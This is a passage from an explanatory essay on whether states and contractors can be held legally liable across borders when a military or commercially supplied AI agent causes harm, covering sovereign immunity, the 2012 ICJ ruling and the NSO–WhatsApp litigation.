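A foreign military is the hardest violator to reach. Suppose the agent in the example belonged to A's army instead of a company. D's courts normally couldn't judge the case, because international law protects states from each other's courts for what they do as governments. The International Court of Justice confirmed in 2012 that this immunity covered Germany even for war crimes its forces committed in Italy during the Second World War. Separate rules protect military property from seizure. D could hold A responsible under international law, but an international court could hear the case only if A had agreed to its jurisdiction.

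Some governments have proposed separate rules for military AI, but no treaty gives an international body the power to penalise a state for breaking them. Neither the AI Act nor the Council of Europe's convention creates such a power.

Private contractors are easier to reach than the governments they work for. American courts rejected NSO's argument that it deserved immunity because it worked for foreign governments. In 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million. The judge later cut this to roughly $4 million, but also barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users. If other countries followed this approach, a commercial developer that supplied an army could be sued even though the army itself was immune. The army could avoid this by building its own models, but few armies could build frontier models without help from a large AI company.
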